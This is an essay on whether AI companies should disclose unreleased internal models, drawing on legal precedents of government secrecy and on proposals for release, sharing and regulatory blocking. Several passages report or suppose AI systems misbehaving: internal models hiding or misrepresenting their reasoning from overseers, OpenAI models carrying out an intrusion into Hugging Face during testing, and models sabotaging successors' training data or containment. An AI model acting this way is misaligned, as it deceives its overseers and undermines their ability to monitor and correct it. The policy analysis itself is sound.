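Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office could therefore learn that one model had helped to build another. However, according to Kwon and Casper, the duty to write the report begins only when the company places the model on the market. If a company uses a model internally for six months and then releases it, the office may learn about that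 use afterwards. If the company never releases it, and internal use does not count as placing it on the market, the office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

### Federal bills and state law

Congress could replace these state rules with a national one, or remove them and put little in their place. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more than California requires. Kwon and Casper consider this circular, because officials cannot request material about models, or from companies, they do not know exist. The bill's main sanction is to ban developers who do not comply from deploying a model, which it defines as giving access to someone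 outside the company. A developer could therefore break the rules for years with an internal model, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower.

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, the draft would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By July the House also had the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes as potentially the first comprehensive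 federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of both chambers had already introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). President Trump had also signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation, only days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

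If Congress set aside the state laws without creating a similar reporting duty, officials could know less than they do now. The quarterly summaries are thin, but the requirement to file them is the clearest duty in American law to report on models that a company never releases. Without that duty, the federal government would depend largely on voluntary testing. A power to block unsafe models would not fill the gap unless it applied to internal use and officials had some way to learn that the models existed.

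### Secret from everyone but the regulator

The main objection to confidential reporting is that the secret stays deep for almost everyone. Telling a regulator does make it somewhat shallower by Pozen's measures, because the regulator's staff have a different job from the people who already knew. Pozen made the same point about telling Justice Department lawyers of an assassination plot. But reporting helps only if the regulator is able and willing to act.

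It is doubtful that the offices receiving these reports can make good use of them at present. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both state laws require officials to review reports of safety incidents, but neither expressly requires anyone to review the summaries about internal use or lets the receiving office halt an internal deployment. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, and that money could pay for specialists. Kwon and Casper think that governments can build the necessary expertise and secure facilities, as they have for banking, nuclear power and medicines. The case for confidential reporting therefore supports creating a capable regulator more than it supports the current arrangements.

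The regulator may also be unwilling to act. Officials who depend on companies for information and expertise can come to share the companies' views, a problem known as regulatory capture. The danger is greater with AI because the government wants to use the models itself. The America First Policy Institute calls hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national security agencies. An agency that relied on a secret model would have its own reasons not to disclose it.

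Surveillance law shows a risk of confidential oversight. The FISA court approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years, and the public could object only after the program was leaked. The comparison is imperfect because an AI regulator could run its own tests instead of relying on one side's account. But voters can't tell whether a regulator is doing its job if they don't know what has been reported to it, and nobody outside could object if officials read about a dangerous model and did nothing.

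Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that the regulator could publish the number of reports it receives. People could then ask what officials had done about those reports without learning anything about a particular model.

But a bare total would not tell them much. Because the state laws are public, anyone can already work out that each large developer should file about four summaries a year. If five companies filed, the total would be about twenty, whatever the summaries contained. It would be more useful to know how many companies had reported an internal model clearly more capable than their best public one, or how many had needed a new safety case. But with so few developers, such a figure might identify one of them. Ranges like those used for surveillance orders, such as 0 to 249, would hide the company but be far too wide to be informative.

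*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies also prepare a public version of each confidential report, with the sensitive parts removed. This would take little extra work because they have to write the reports anyway. If the public version had to mention each model, the public would learn that each one exists and the regulator would still get the details.

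California would probably have to change its law to require any of this, since the annual report under SB 53 covers only incidents. New York's office has more freedom, because its annual report, first due in January 2028, may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as the report does not compromise trade secrets or security. The office could therefore publish the number of companies with an internal model well ahead of their public ones, if its rules required companies to report this.

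## The case for keeping existence secret

If the FBI confirms that it has an investigative file on a named teacher, that alone can damage the teacher's reputation, even if the file's contents stay secret. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the US Office of Government Information Services, which mediates disputes over records requests, lists personal privacy and national security as two of the most common reasons why agencies refuse to say whether records exist. People who want to keep the existence of some AI models secret think that confirming a model exists could similarly do harm, by helping thieves or rivals.

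### The ship that gave the refusal its name

A Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in March 1968. The Soviet navy searched for months without finding the wreck, but American intelligence located it. The CIA wanted to raise it from about 17,000 feet without the Soviets noticing, so it had a unique ship built, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. The billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story by announcing that the ship would mine minerals from the ocean floor. The salvage began in June 1974.

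If the CIA had revealed that summer that it had a secret interest in this ship, and nothing more, the Soviet navy would have known which ship to watch and could probably have guessed why. That might have ended the operation as surely as a full account.

The cover failed after burglars stole papers from a Hughes office, and newspapers reported the story in early 1975. Harriet Phillippi, a correspondent for Rolling Stone, then asked the CIA for records of its attempts to persuade journalists not to publish. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on her lawsuit in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976).

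The court reversed a judgment in the CIA's favour, though people often describe the ruling as approving the agency's refusal. Phillippi accepted that national security might sometimes justify such a refusal, and the court did not decide whether it did in this case. It compared her to someone requesting a document that reads either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". The CIA first had to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why it was withholding that document. Phillippi could then challenge the explanation, and a judge should consider secret evidence only after that, if necessary.

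Later cases established that an agency may give a Glomar response only if confirming or denying that the records exist would itself cause a harm covered by one of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

The original refusal lasted about two years. In May 1977, the new Carter administration admitted that the CIA was responsible for the project and had 154 documents matching Phillippi's request. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981), the agency released 16 of them in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4. The court let the agency keep the rest secret because it might reveal the project's purpose and how far it had succeeded. The CIA could therefore admit that the records existed and still protect their most sensitive content. But the press had already exposed the operation by then, so this doesn't show that an admission would have been safe while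 the ship was at sea.

### Refusing when there is nothing to hide

A Glomar response works only if the agency also gives it when it has no records. Suppose a student at each of 100 universities asks the CIA whether it has secret contacts on their campus, and it has contacts at ten. If the CIA says "no" to ninety students and "no comment" to the other ten, anyone who compares the replies can identify the ten campuses. To keep those contacts secret, it has to give all 100 students the same reply.

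The CIA received a real request of this kind from Nathan Gardels, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to a press report, *U.C.L.A. Spooks, If Any, Are Safe*, a Senate committee had already disclosed that hundreds of academics at more than 100 American colleges had covert links to the agency. The public knew about the practice but not which campuses it involved. The CIA refused the request, arguing that naming a campus would show foreign intelligence services where to look. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Gardels v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1982).

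This creates a problem for a similar exception in an AI disclosure law. If the law let developers decline to say whether they had a model far ahead of their public ones, and only those with such a model declined, refusing would reveal that they had one. To prevent that, every developer would have to decline every time, so the public would learn nothing.

The case closest to AI concerned dealings between a technology company and a spy agency. After hackers attacked Google in January 2010, newspapers reported that the company had contacted the National Security Agency (NSA). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for records of any agreement or communication with Google about security. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's refusal to say whether it had any. Part of the NSA's job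 is to protect government computers, many of which run commercial software. Confirming or denying that the records existed might reveal whether the agency had investigated the attack and considered it a threat to those computers.

The court added that companies might hesitate to approach the NSA if a records request could expose the contact. An AI developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model might hesitate for the same reason. But Google had already announced on its blog that it was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities", so disclosing the work in general terms evidently did not deter it. The ruling is also weak evidence that disclosure would have done harm, because a 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities without requiring the agency to show any specific danger.

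In all these cases, the person asking chose the question. Phillippi asked about a particular ship and Gardels about particular campuses, so a "yes" would have revealed much of the content. The Office of Government Information Services advises people who receive a Glomar response to consider a broader request, since the agency may already have acknowledged the wider category. Under a general disclosure law, the legislature would choose the question and could make it broad enough that an honest answer did little damage. It would also have to avoid the mistake Pozen identified, making the question so broad that the answer was worthless.

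### Harmless facts that add up

Officials also defend keeping existence secret with the "mosaic theory", the idea that an adversary can combine individually harmless facts to learn something harmful. Suppose a rival knows from planning records that an AI company's new data centre opened in March, and the company discloses in September that it has a much stronger model. The rival can then estimate how long the training took and how much computing power it used, although the company disclosed neither.

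The US Supreme Court accepted reasoning of this kind in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), and it became more prominent after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2003, the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold the names of people it had detained in its investigation of the attacks. The government had argued that a full list might show al-Qaeda how the investigation was going. Judge David Tatel dissented, objecting that the majority had accepted the government's predictions too readily. Officials have used similar reasoning about numbers, for example when Twitter sued to publish exact counts of the surveillance orders it received.

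Pozen criticised the theory in a 2005 article, mainly because it is hard to disprove. Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, and a judge who doesn't know what else an adversary has cannot easily say that another fact would be useless. The theory is sometimes true, because intelligence analysts do combine scraps of information. But an official could reasonably be required to explain which other facts an adversary is likely to have and what the new one would add. In the data centre example, most of the harm comes from the date, so the company could give the year instead of the month.

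### The satellites that everyone knew about

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from space in August 1960 under a secret programme called Corona. The government claimed the satellites were for scientific research. The following year, it created the National Reconnaissance Office to run its spy satellites and kept the office's existence secret until 1992.

The secrecy must have had another purpose besides hiding the satellites from the Soviet Union, because Soviet radar could track them and Soviet officials soon complained about spying from space. It also helped both governments avoid a public quarrel. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the US government admitted that it had been spying, which helped wreck a summit in Paris. If the US government had boasted about its satellites, Soviet leaders might have felt they had to respond to those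 too.

Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer who has spent much of his career fighting official secrecy, accepts this kind of argument. In *Known Unknowns* (2013), he grants that a foreign government may feel able to ignore press reports about the CIA's activities on its territory, but not an official confirmation. He gives the similar example of a secret informant who keeps working after a newspaper speculates about her identity, but might stop if the CIA confirmed it.

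The two superpowers' 1972 arms control agreements covered spy satellites without naming them. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". President Carter finally acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites to check compliance with arms agreements. He was trying to build support for a new treaty, and Americans had more reason to trust it if they knew their government could detect cheating.

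Acknowledging its spy satellites seems to have done the United States little harm. The Soviet Union, which had its own satellites, continued to tolerate American ones, and the United States kept its pictures and the details of its cameras secret. It didn't release the Corona photographs until 1995, when they were more than twenty years old.

Acknowledging the National Reconnaissance Office in 1992 may have done more harm to the office itself, because it made outside scrutiny easier. In 1994, senators complained that they had not known the full cost of its new headquarters, more than $300 million. It then emerged that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds. Secrecy about the office's existence had made it easier for officials to avoid questions about these problems, though it had not caused them.

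Early secrecy about satellites probably helped keep the peace, but it served a diplomatic need that an AI company rarely has. No foreign government has to respond when a company says its engineers are using an unreleased model. The argument for secrecy would apply better to a government that secretly used a model against another state.

### After officials have spoken

The argument for a Glomar response becomes much weaker once officials discuss the secret themselves. In January 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill suspected terrorists. The agency refused to say whether it had any, arguing that an answer would reveal whether it took part in drone strikes or at least had "an intelligence interest" in them.

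In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, called strikes in Pakistan very precise and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, publicly acknowledged American drone strikes in 2012. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, calling it "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". Nobody had officially said that the CIA itself flew drones, but the judges did not believe that its director could have vouched for the strikes' precision if the agency had no documents about them.

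The CIA had also changed its position in a related case about the killing of American citizens. In November 2011, it told the ACLU that the existence of any records was properly classified. Seven months later, the head of its clandestine service wrote in *Declaration of John Bennett* (Bennett, 2012) that the agency could confirm their existence "without harming national security". He said that speeches by the attorney general and Brennan had changed the situation. That may be true, but it also means the government could decide when the fact stopped being dangerous.

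The CIA still wanted to give what it called a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it had records but refusing to count or describe them. This is almost exactly an existence disclosure. The D.C. Circuit thought such a response might be legitimate in some cases where a Glomar response was not, but only in unusual circumstances and with a particularly persuasive explanation. After the case returned to the lower court, the CIA acknowledged 12 legal memoranda and thousands of other documents, according to Courthouse News. The judge ordered it to release almost nothing beyond a redacted version of one paper. As with the submarine, the agency had to admit that the records existed but could keep nearly all their content secret.

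Courts have kept the 2013 ruling narrow. In 2014, a Senate committee reported that the CIA had kept "operational control" of fourteen detainees after moving them to Guantánamo Bay. When a detainee's lawyer asked for records about this, the CIA produced two documents with deletions, withheld a third and refused to say whether it had others. The D.C. Circuit's *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024) upheld the refusal, holding that only the agency or its parent body, which for the CIA means the president, can officially acknowledge a secret. The committee's report didn't count, even though the CIA had reviewed it before publication. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* complains that the agency is using such refusals "more and more".

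The exception for parent bodies has some practical effect. In a case about an old heroin investigation in Chicago, a judge stopped the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration from giving certain Glomar responses because the Justice Department, to which both belong, had already filed a document acknowledging their investigations, according to the summary in *Court opinion issued Apr. 8, 2025* (Blutstein, 2025).

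Jaffer, who argued the drone case for the ACLU, thinks governments also stay silent about well-known facts to avoid answering for them. The Supreme Court considered a similar dispute over a secret CIA prison that journalists had long reported was in Poland. In 2022, it ruled that two former CIA contractors did not have to give evidence that would confirm the prison's location. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the government wanted to avoid "further embarrassment for past misdeeds", according to HSToday's *CIA Black Sites Are State Secrets, the Supreme Court Rules*. An agency can have a real need for secrecy and also want to avoid embarrassment, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the agency check its claim.

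### What a rival could learn about an AI model

The best argument for hiding an AI model's existence is that knowing something is possible makes it easier to do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued after the Second World War that the most valuable fact anyone could publish about the atomic bomb was that it existed. Once scientists know a problem has an answer, they stop wondering whether to give up on it.

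Something similar may have happened in AI. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI's success probably encouraged others to spend more on the same approach. But DeepSeek may already have been working on that approach, and its engineers could also use o1 and read what OpenAI had written about it. No one can say how much a bare statement that OpenAI had a stronger model would have helped them.

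If a company disclosed only that a model beats its best product by a certain margin, rivals would not learn whether the improvement came from a new method, better data or a larger computer. A description of a particular ability that nobody had thought possible would help them much more. Companies can limit that risk by wording their notices carefully, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they announced weaknesses in internet cryptography in December 2026 without naming the algorithms.

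*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives a more commercial example. If a company says that an internal model is from a different family than its public ones, competitors might learn of a new training run well before release. The paper suggests telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. This seems a sensible compromise for information that loses its value within months, although the delay also gives the public less chance to object to the model.

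Companies could also rely on trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though this protection is not absolute. In *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, Rochelle Dreyfuss (2024) discusses ways to require disclosure of "deep secrets", which society needs and rivals are unlikely to discover for themselves, while still serving the legitimate purposes of trade secrecy. Her examples include the know-how for making crucial medical supplies, and the algorithms and training data that people need to see to defend their rights against automated decisions.

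Dreyfuss uses "deep" differently from Pozen, since outsiders may know that a drug company has a manufacturing process. She is also concerned with a secret's content, which is more valuable to a competitor than the fact that the secret exists. If the law can sometimes require a company to reveal an algorithm, it is hard to see why trade secrecy should always prevent it from requiring a company to disclose that an unreleased model exists, though the public would still need a good reason for wanting to know.

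### Thieves, races and publicity

The most serious security argument for secrecy is that disclosure could help thieves learn which company has the strongest model. METR acknowledges that hiding a model gives it some protection. A small criminal group might use a public notice to choose its target. A foreign intelligence service is less likely to need one, because it already has reason to watch every leading developer. If it can get far enough into a company's network to copy a model's weights, it can probably find the model without a notice.

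It is hard to keep something's existence secret when many people know about it. In *Secrecy's End* (2021), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway notes that more than 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2019, and doubts that so many people can keep secrets. She argues that the trade-off between democracy and security is "mostly illusory", because a government that classifies too much pays less attention to the secrets that matter. One example of overclassification is a "Merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret, which a former head of the NSA recalled receiving.

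An AI company has far fewer people than that, but most of Anthropic's staff could use its unannounced model in February 2026. Hathaway's argument suggests that such a company would do better to focus on protecting the model's weights than on hiding its existence. She still thinks secrecy has some use, and concludes that if the government abolished its classification system, officials would go on keeping secrets in less transparent and less effective ways. Similarly, a company under pressure to disclose too much might stop writing things down.

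Disclosure might also make competitors hurry. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that if a company reveals that it is shifting much of its computing power to internal work, others may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements of it.

Secrecy can also drive a race. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and some officials forecast that it would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, partly thanks to Corona photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then, the fear had helped to justify a large American build-up. An AI company that hears rumours about a rival's secret model may likewise assume the worst. But accurate information calms people only if the truth is less alarming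 than the rumour. A notice confirming that a rival is far ahead would probably alarm the company more.

Another worry is that companies would use these disclosures for publicity. Saying that a model is too powerful to release can impress investors and customers, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. A legal duty to disclose could make such statements seem official. Lawmakers could limit such boasting by requiring a short standard form and penalising false entries.

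Companies can also gain publicity from secret models, which weakens their other arguments for hiding them. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large advance in hacking ability, before releasing it. A developer that talks about an unreleased model when this suits it cannot easily claim that admitting that the next one exists would be dangerous. It might still have a good reason to hide a particular model, such as not having finished setting up its security, but it should have to give that reason to somebody who can check it.

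## The case that admitting existence is too little

Suppose an AI company announces that its staff are using a model much stronger than any it sells, and says nothing more. Journalists and legislators could ask about the model, but the company could decline to answer and carry on as before. Some critics think such an admission would make the company look open without changing what it does. They want the company to release the model or publish the evidence about its risks, or a regulator to have the power to stop its use.

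### Illegal conduct behind a shallow secret

The history of government secrecy gives this complaint some support. Pozen and others consider deep secrets the most dangerous kind, but Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, argues that shallow secrets can be "no less problematic" when they keep courts and the public from reviewing illegal conduct. People often need to know how officials carry out a policy before they can tell whether it is lawful. Officials can also leak the details that favour them and withhold the rest, so that more people hear about the secret without being better able to hold the officials to account.

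Americans knew about their government's drone strikes, for example, but could not read its reasons for considering them lawful. When The New York Times sued to see those reasons, Judge Colleen McMahon found in 2013 that the law let the government withhold them, although she called the problem "a veritable Catch-22".

Condon's other main example is less clear-cut. Newspapers reported in 2005 and 2006 that the NSA was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants, but reform became a real prospect only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Condon takes this as a sign that knowing about the surveillance had achieved little. But the leaks showed the scale of the surveillance and exposed other programmes, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from new details about the known surveillance and how much from the discovery of other programmes.

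Condon wants judges to order disclosure more readily when someone plausibly claims that the government broke the law. Most of the courts she reviews had treated illegality as irrelevant. Her remedy would be less effective with AI companies, because using a powerful model internally is usually legal. A notice that the model exists would not show whether the company was monitoring it as promised, and breaking such a promise might not be an offence.

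### Release before research

One way to avoid this problem is to make the company release the model. The idea builds on a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

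Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. It will hold each new advanced model back from this work for 14 days and may extend the period later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Lifland stresses that the first figure is very uncertain, and it is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

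A company could sit out either waiting period without telling the public that the model existed. Patel would therefore change the rule to require that a model be available to the public for at least 90 days before the company uses it to help build a successor. Companies could still take as long as they needed to prepare a release. They could also train the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

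Patel expects companies to reply that their best models are too dangerous to release. He answers that such models are far too dangerous to build their own successors, and compares the companies to someone who thinks a pit bull is unsafe to take to the park and so leaves it at home with the baby. A model in public use might help somebody make a weapon, but one that does AI research might tamper with the training data of later models or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. Patel thinks a company has to solve every problem of public release before it can trust a model to do AI research.

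That last claim is too strong, because the two uses expose a model to different people. Amodei's essay separates the risk that people misuse a model from the risk that humans lose control of it. The first depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The second depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A model might never pursue aims of its own but still explain how to make a nerve agent if the user phrases the question cleverly. Giving this model to millions of strangers would be reckless, but a few hundred vetted engineers could probably use it to write training code. The company would need to protect the model from thieves and disloyal staff, but its safeguards would not have to withstand hostile users among the general public.

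Patel is more persuasive about monitoring. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a stranger with a weapon, there is little reason to trust them to catch it sabotaging the company's research. Mills's anonymous sources told her that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people watching them. Staff supervision also failed in the Hugging Face attack, which happened without a malicious user. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected the intrusion, and days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). But the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models, and Patel's rule would still allow companies to test models before release.

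It is also unclear how much 90 days without incident would prove. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's case convincing but doubts this part. The public mostly asks a model for things like essays, advice and software, and few users can give it a chance to corrupt its successor. If the public version also refuses to do AI research, the trial would not test the work that worries Patel most. A company in a hurry to start on its next model would also have a new reason to release the current one before its safeguards were ready.

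The rule might do more for public knowledge than for safety testing. People could use a model about as capable as the one building its successor, whereas Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models are several months ahead on the company's older trend. Patel argues that this access would alert the public and governments, and make it harder for one company to gain overwhelming power in private. He thinks fear of a backlash over lost jobs could give companies another reason to hold models back. He cites an estimate in a leaked investment letter that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. If serving customers becomes a small part of the business, the company has less to lose by keeping its best models to itself.

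### Sharing the model with rivals

A more limited proposal, called internal model transparency, would give access to competitors instead of the public. Once a company let its own staff use a model, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at other leading AI companies.

The aim is to make companies less eager to automate AI research. The company with the best coding model can now use it to improve its other models faster than its rivals can. Suppose Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind leads in scientific data. If both can use Anthropic's coding model, DeepMind can combine it with its own data and build the better science model. Anthropic would gain less from its lead in coding, and each company would have some reason to let the others pay for that work. Companies do care about this kind of access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's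 staff had been using its coding tool.

Rival safety teams could also test each model, and the proposal's author suggests adding outside investigators such as METR. Some people who knew about the model would then have good reasons to complain about it.

The author concedes that the rule could speed up AI progress at first by helping companies that had fallen behind. Somebody would have to decide which companies it covered. A company might offer its rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and the US government does not yet have the technical staff to check. Coding models also earn a lot of money, so companies would keep building them. Chinese companies could continue as before unless China joined the scheme, which the author thinks it might do because sharing helps whoever is behind.

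Sharing access to the model would also increase the risk of theft. Each company with access would give spies and disloyal employees another place to reach the model, even if the weights stayed with the developer. The public might still not know that the model existed.

### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks outsiders mainly lack evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For example, a company may report that a model scored well on behavioural tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training made the model trustworthy or taught it to pass the tests. Sending an auditor to verify such a claim would achieve little. Cotra would rather companies and outside investigators produced much more evidence and published as much of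 it as they could.

She expects this to help the companies first. They need to know what others are doing in enough detail to copy it, but sharing this privately is socially and legally hard, so they learn mostly from what their competitors publish. Published evidence would also let independent scientists join the argument over safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but would gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because they can't tell whether an investigation was thorough or lenient when the evaluator announces only that a company's precautions are adequate.

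This goes well beyond disclosing existence. A scientist who learns only that a company has a powerful internal model has nothing to study. Cotra accepts that publication will never be complete, because companies have trade secrets to protect and evaluators have limited time. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR explained its methods but left out the prompts and code it had used, and its reports on companies can contain redactions.

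The proposal has a drawback that Cotra's essay does not discuss at length. Details that help a competitor copy a safeguard may also help someone get around it, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to report some of these details only in confidence. Publishing test results is usually safer than publishing a description of how the monitors work.

The AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works, goes further. Its plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and anyone could run the same experiments. People could then discuss any research they objected to and perhaps ban it. Hardly any secrets would remain to disclose. But a country that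 did this alone would be giving its research to its rivals, so the idea depends on a treaty that does not exist.

### The power to say no

People who have all this evidence may still be unable to act on it. Amodei reached a similar conclusion about the laws his own company had supported, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

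The November essay covers secret models much more clearly than the June essay, which was mostly about releasing models. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Neither California's law nor New York's expressly lets officials halt internal use.

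Amodei also thinks that a company should not escape liability for harm just because it complied with AI legislation, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both. Liability matters for disclosure because a company could otherwise announce a dangerous model and later argue in court that it had done what the law required.

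David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but regulators of cars and aircraft have decades of crashes to learn from. Cotra's complaint about the state of the science also applies, because officials need some way to tell that a model is too dangerous before they block it. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions will be unavoidable, but prefers them to letting companies judge their own work.

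Public disclosure would still be needed if officials had the power to block models. If they secretly stopped one company from using a secret model and let its rival continue, nobody outside could ask whether they were protecting the public or doing someone a favour. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and it is hard to see how that could work if the public never learned that officials had made a decision.

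### Why an admission may have to come first

Supporters of existence disclosure can accept much of this criticism and still want companies to admit that a model exists. The admission is a small burden compared with releasing the model or publishing a full set of test results, and the stronger rules depend on somebody knowing which models exist. An agency cannot enforce a 90-day wait without knowing when the company finished the model and when staff began to use it, and rivals cannot demand access to a model they have never heard of.

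Disclosure can also create demand for stronger rules. Eight days before Patel, Brinton proposed nearly the same rule and based the case for it on METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models. Without the chart, it would have been much harder to argue that the gap was large enough to need a law. But the chart also gave the models' scores, so merely admitting that the models existed might have had less effect.

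Amodei gives a similar account of legislation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, partly hoping they would produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. But when he explains why stronger rules are now possible, his main example is Mythos Preview and the hacking risks it revealed, and he does not credit anything companies had reported under those laws.

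If lawmakers go step by step, they may stop after the first step. California's legislators kept the reports in SB 53 but dropped the independent audits, and they could treat a public notice as a reason to put off anything stricter. Amodei himself warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to pass a law. If he is right, passing a disclosure law and waiting to see what it turned up would be risky. Legislators could instead put the notice and the power to block a model in the same bill, so that officials could act on the first alarming disclosure without waiting for another law.

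## Can people act on knowing only that a secret exists?

Supporters of public notice expect people who learn that a secret exists to ask about it, complain or sue, while critics expect those efforts to fail without the details. Two episodes test these predictions. In 2011, two US senators warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but they could say almost nothing more for two years. In November 2026, METR announced that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from METR's published assessment of the company.

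### How "relevant" came to cover almost everyone

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA court for an order to obtain "any tangible things", including a company's business records. In March 2006, Congress added an apparent limit by requiring the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation, such as one into terrorism.

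The NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's authority alone, and the government now wanted a court order for it. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government's argument was roughly this:

1. Terrorists use ordinary phones, so the records of their calls are mixed in with everyone else's.
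2. Analysts who know one suspect's number can look for his associates by tracing who called whom, sometimes years back.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which records the tracing will need, and phone companies may delete the old ones.
4. Therefore, the whole collection is relevant, although almost all of it concerns people with no link to terrorism.

A FISA court judge approved the collection on May 24, 2006, and the court kept renewing it, usually every 90 days. Analysts could begin a search only from a number they had good reason to connect with a terrorist group, but could then follow calls three steps out from that number. If everyone in the chain had called 100 different people, one search would take in about a million people.

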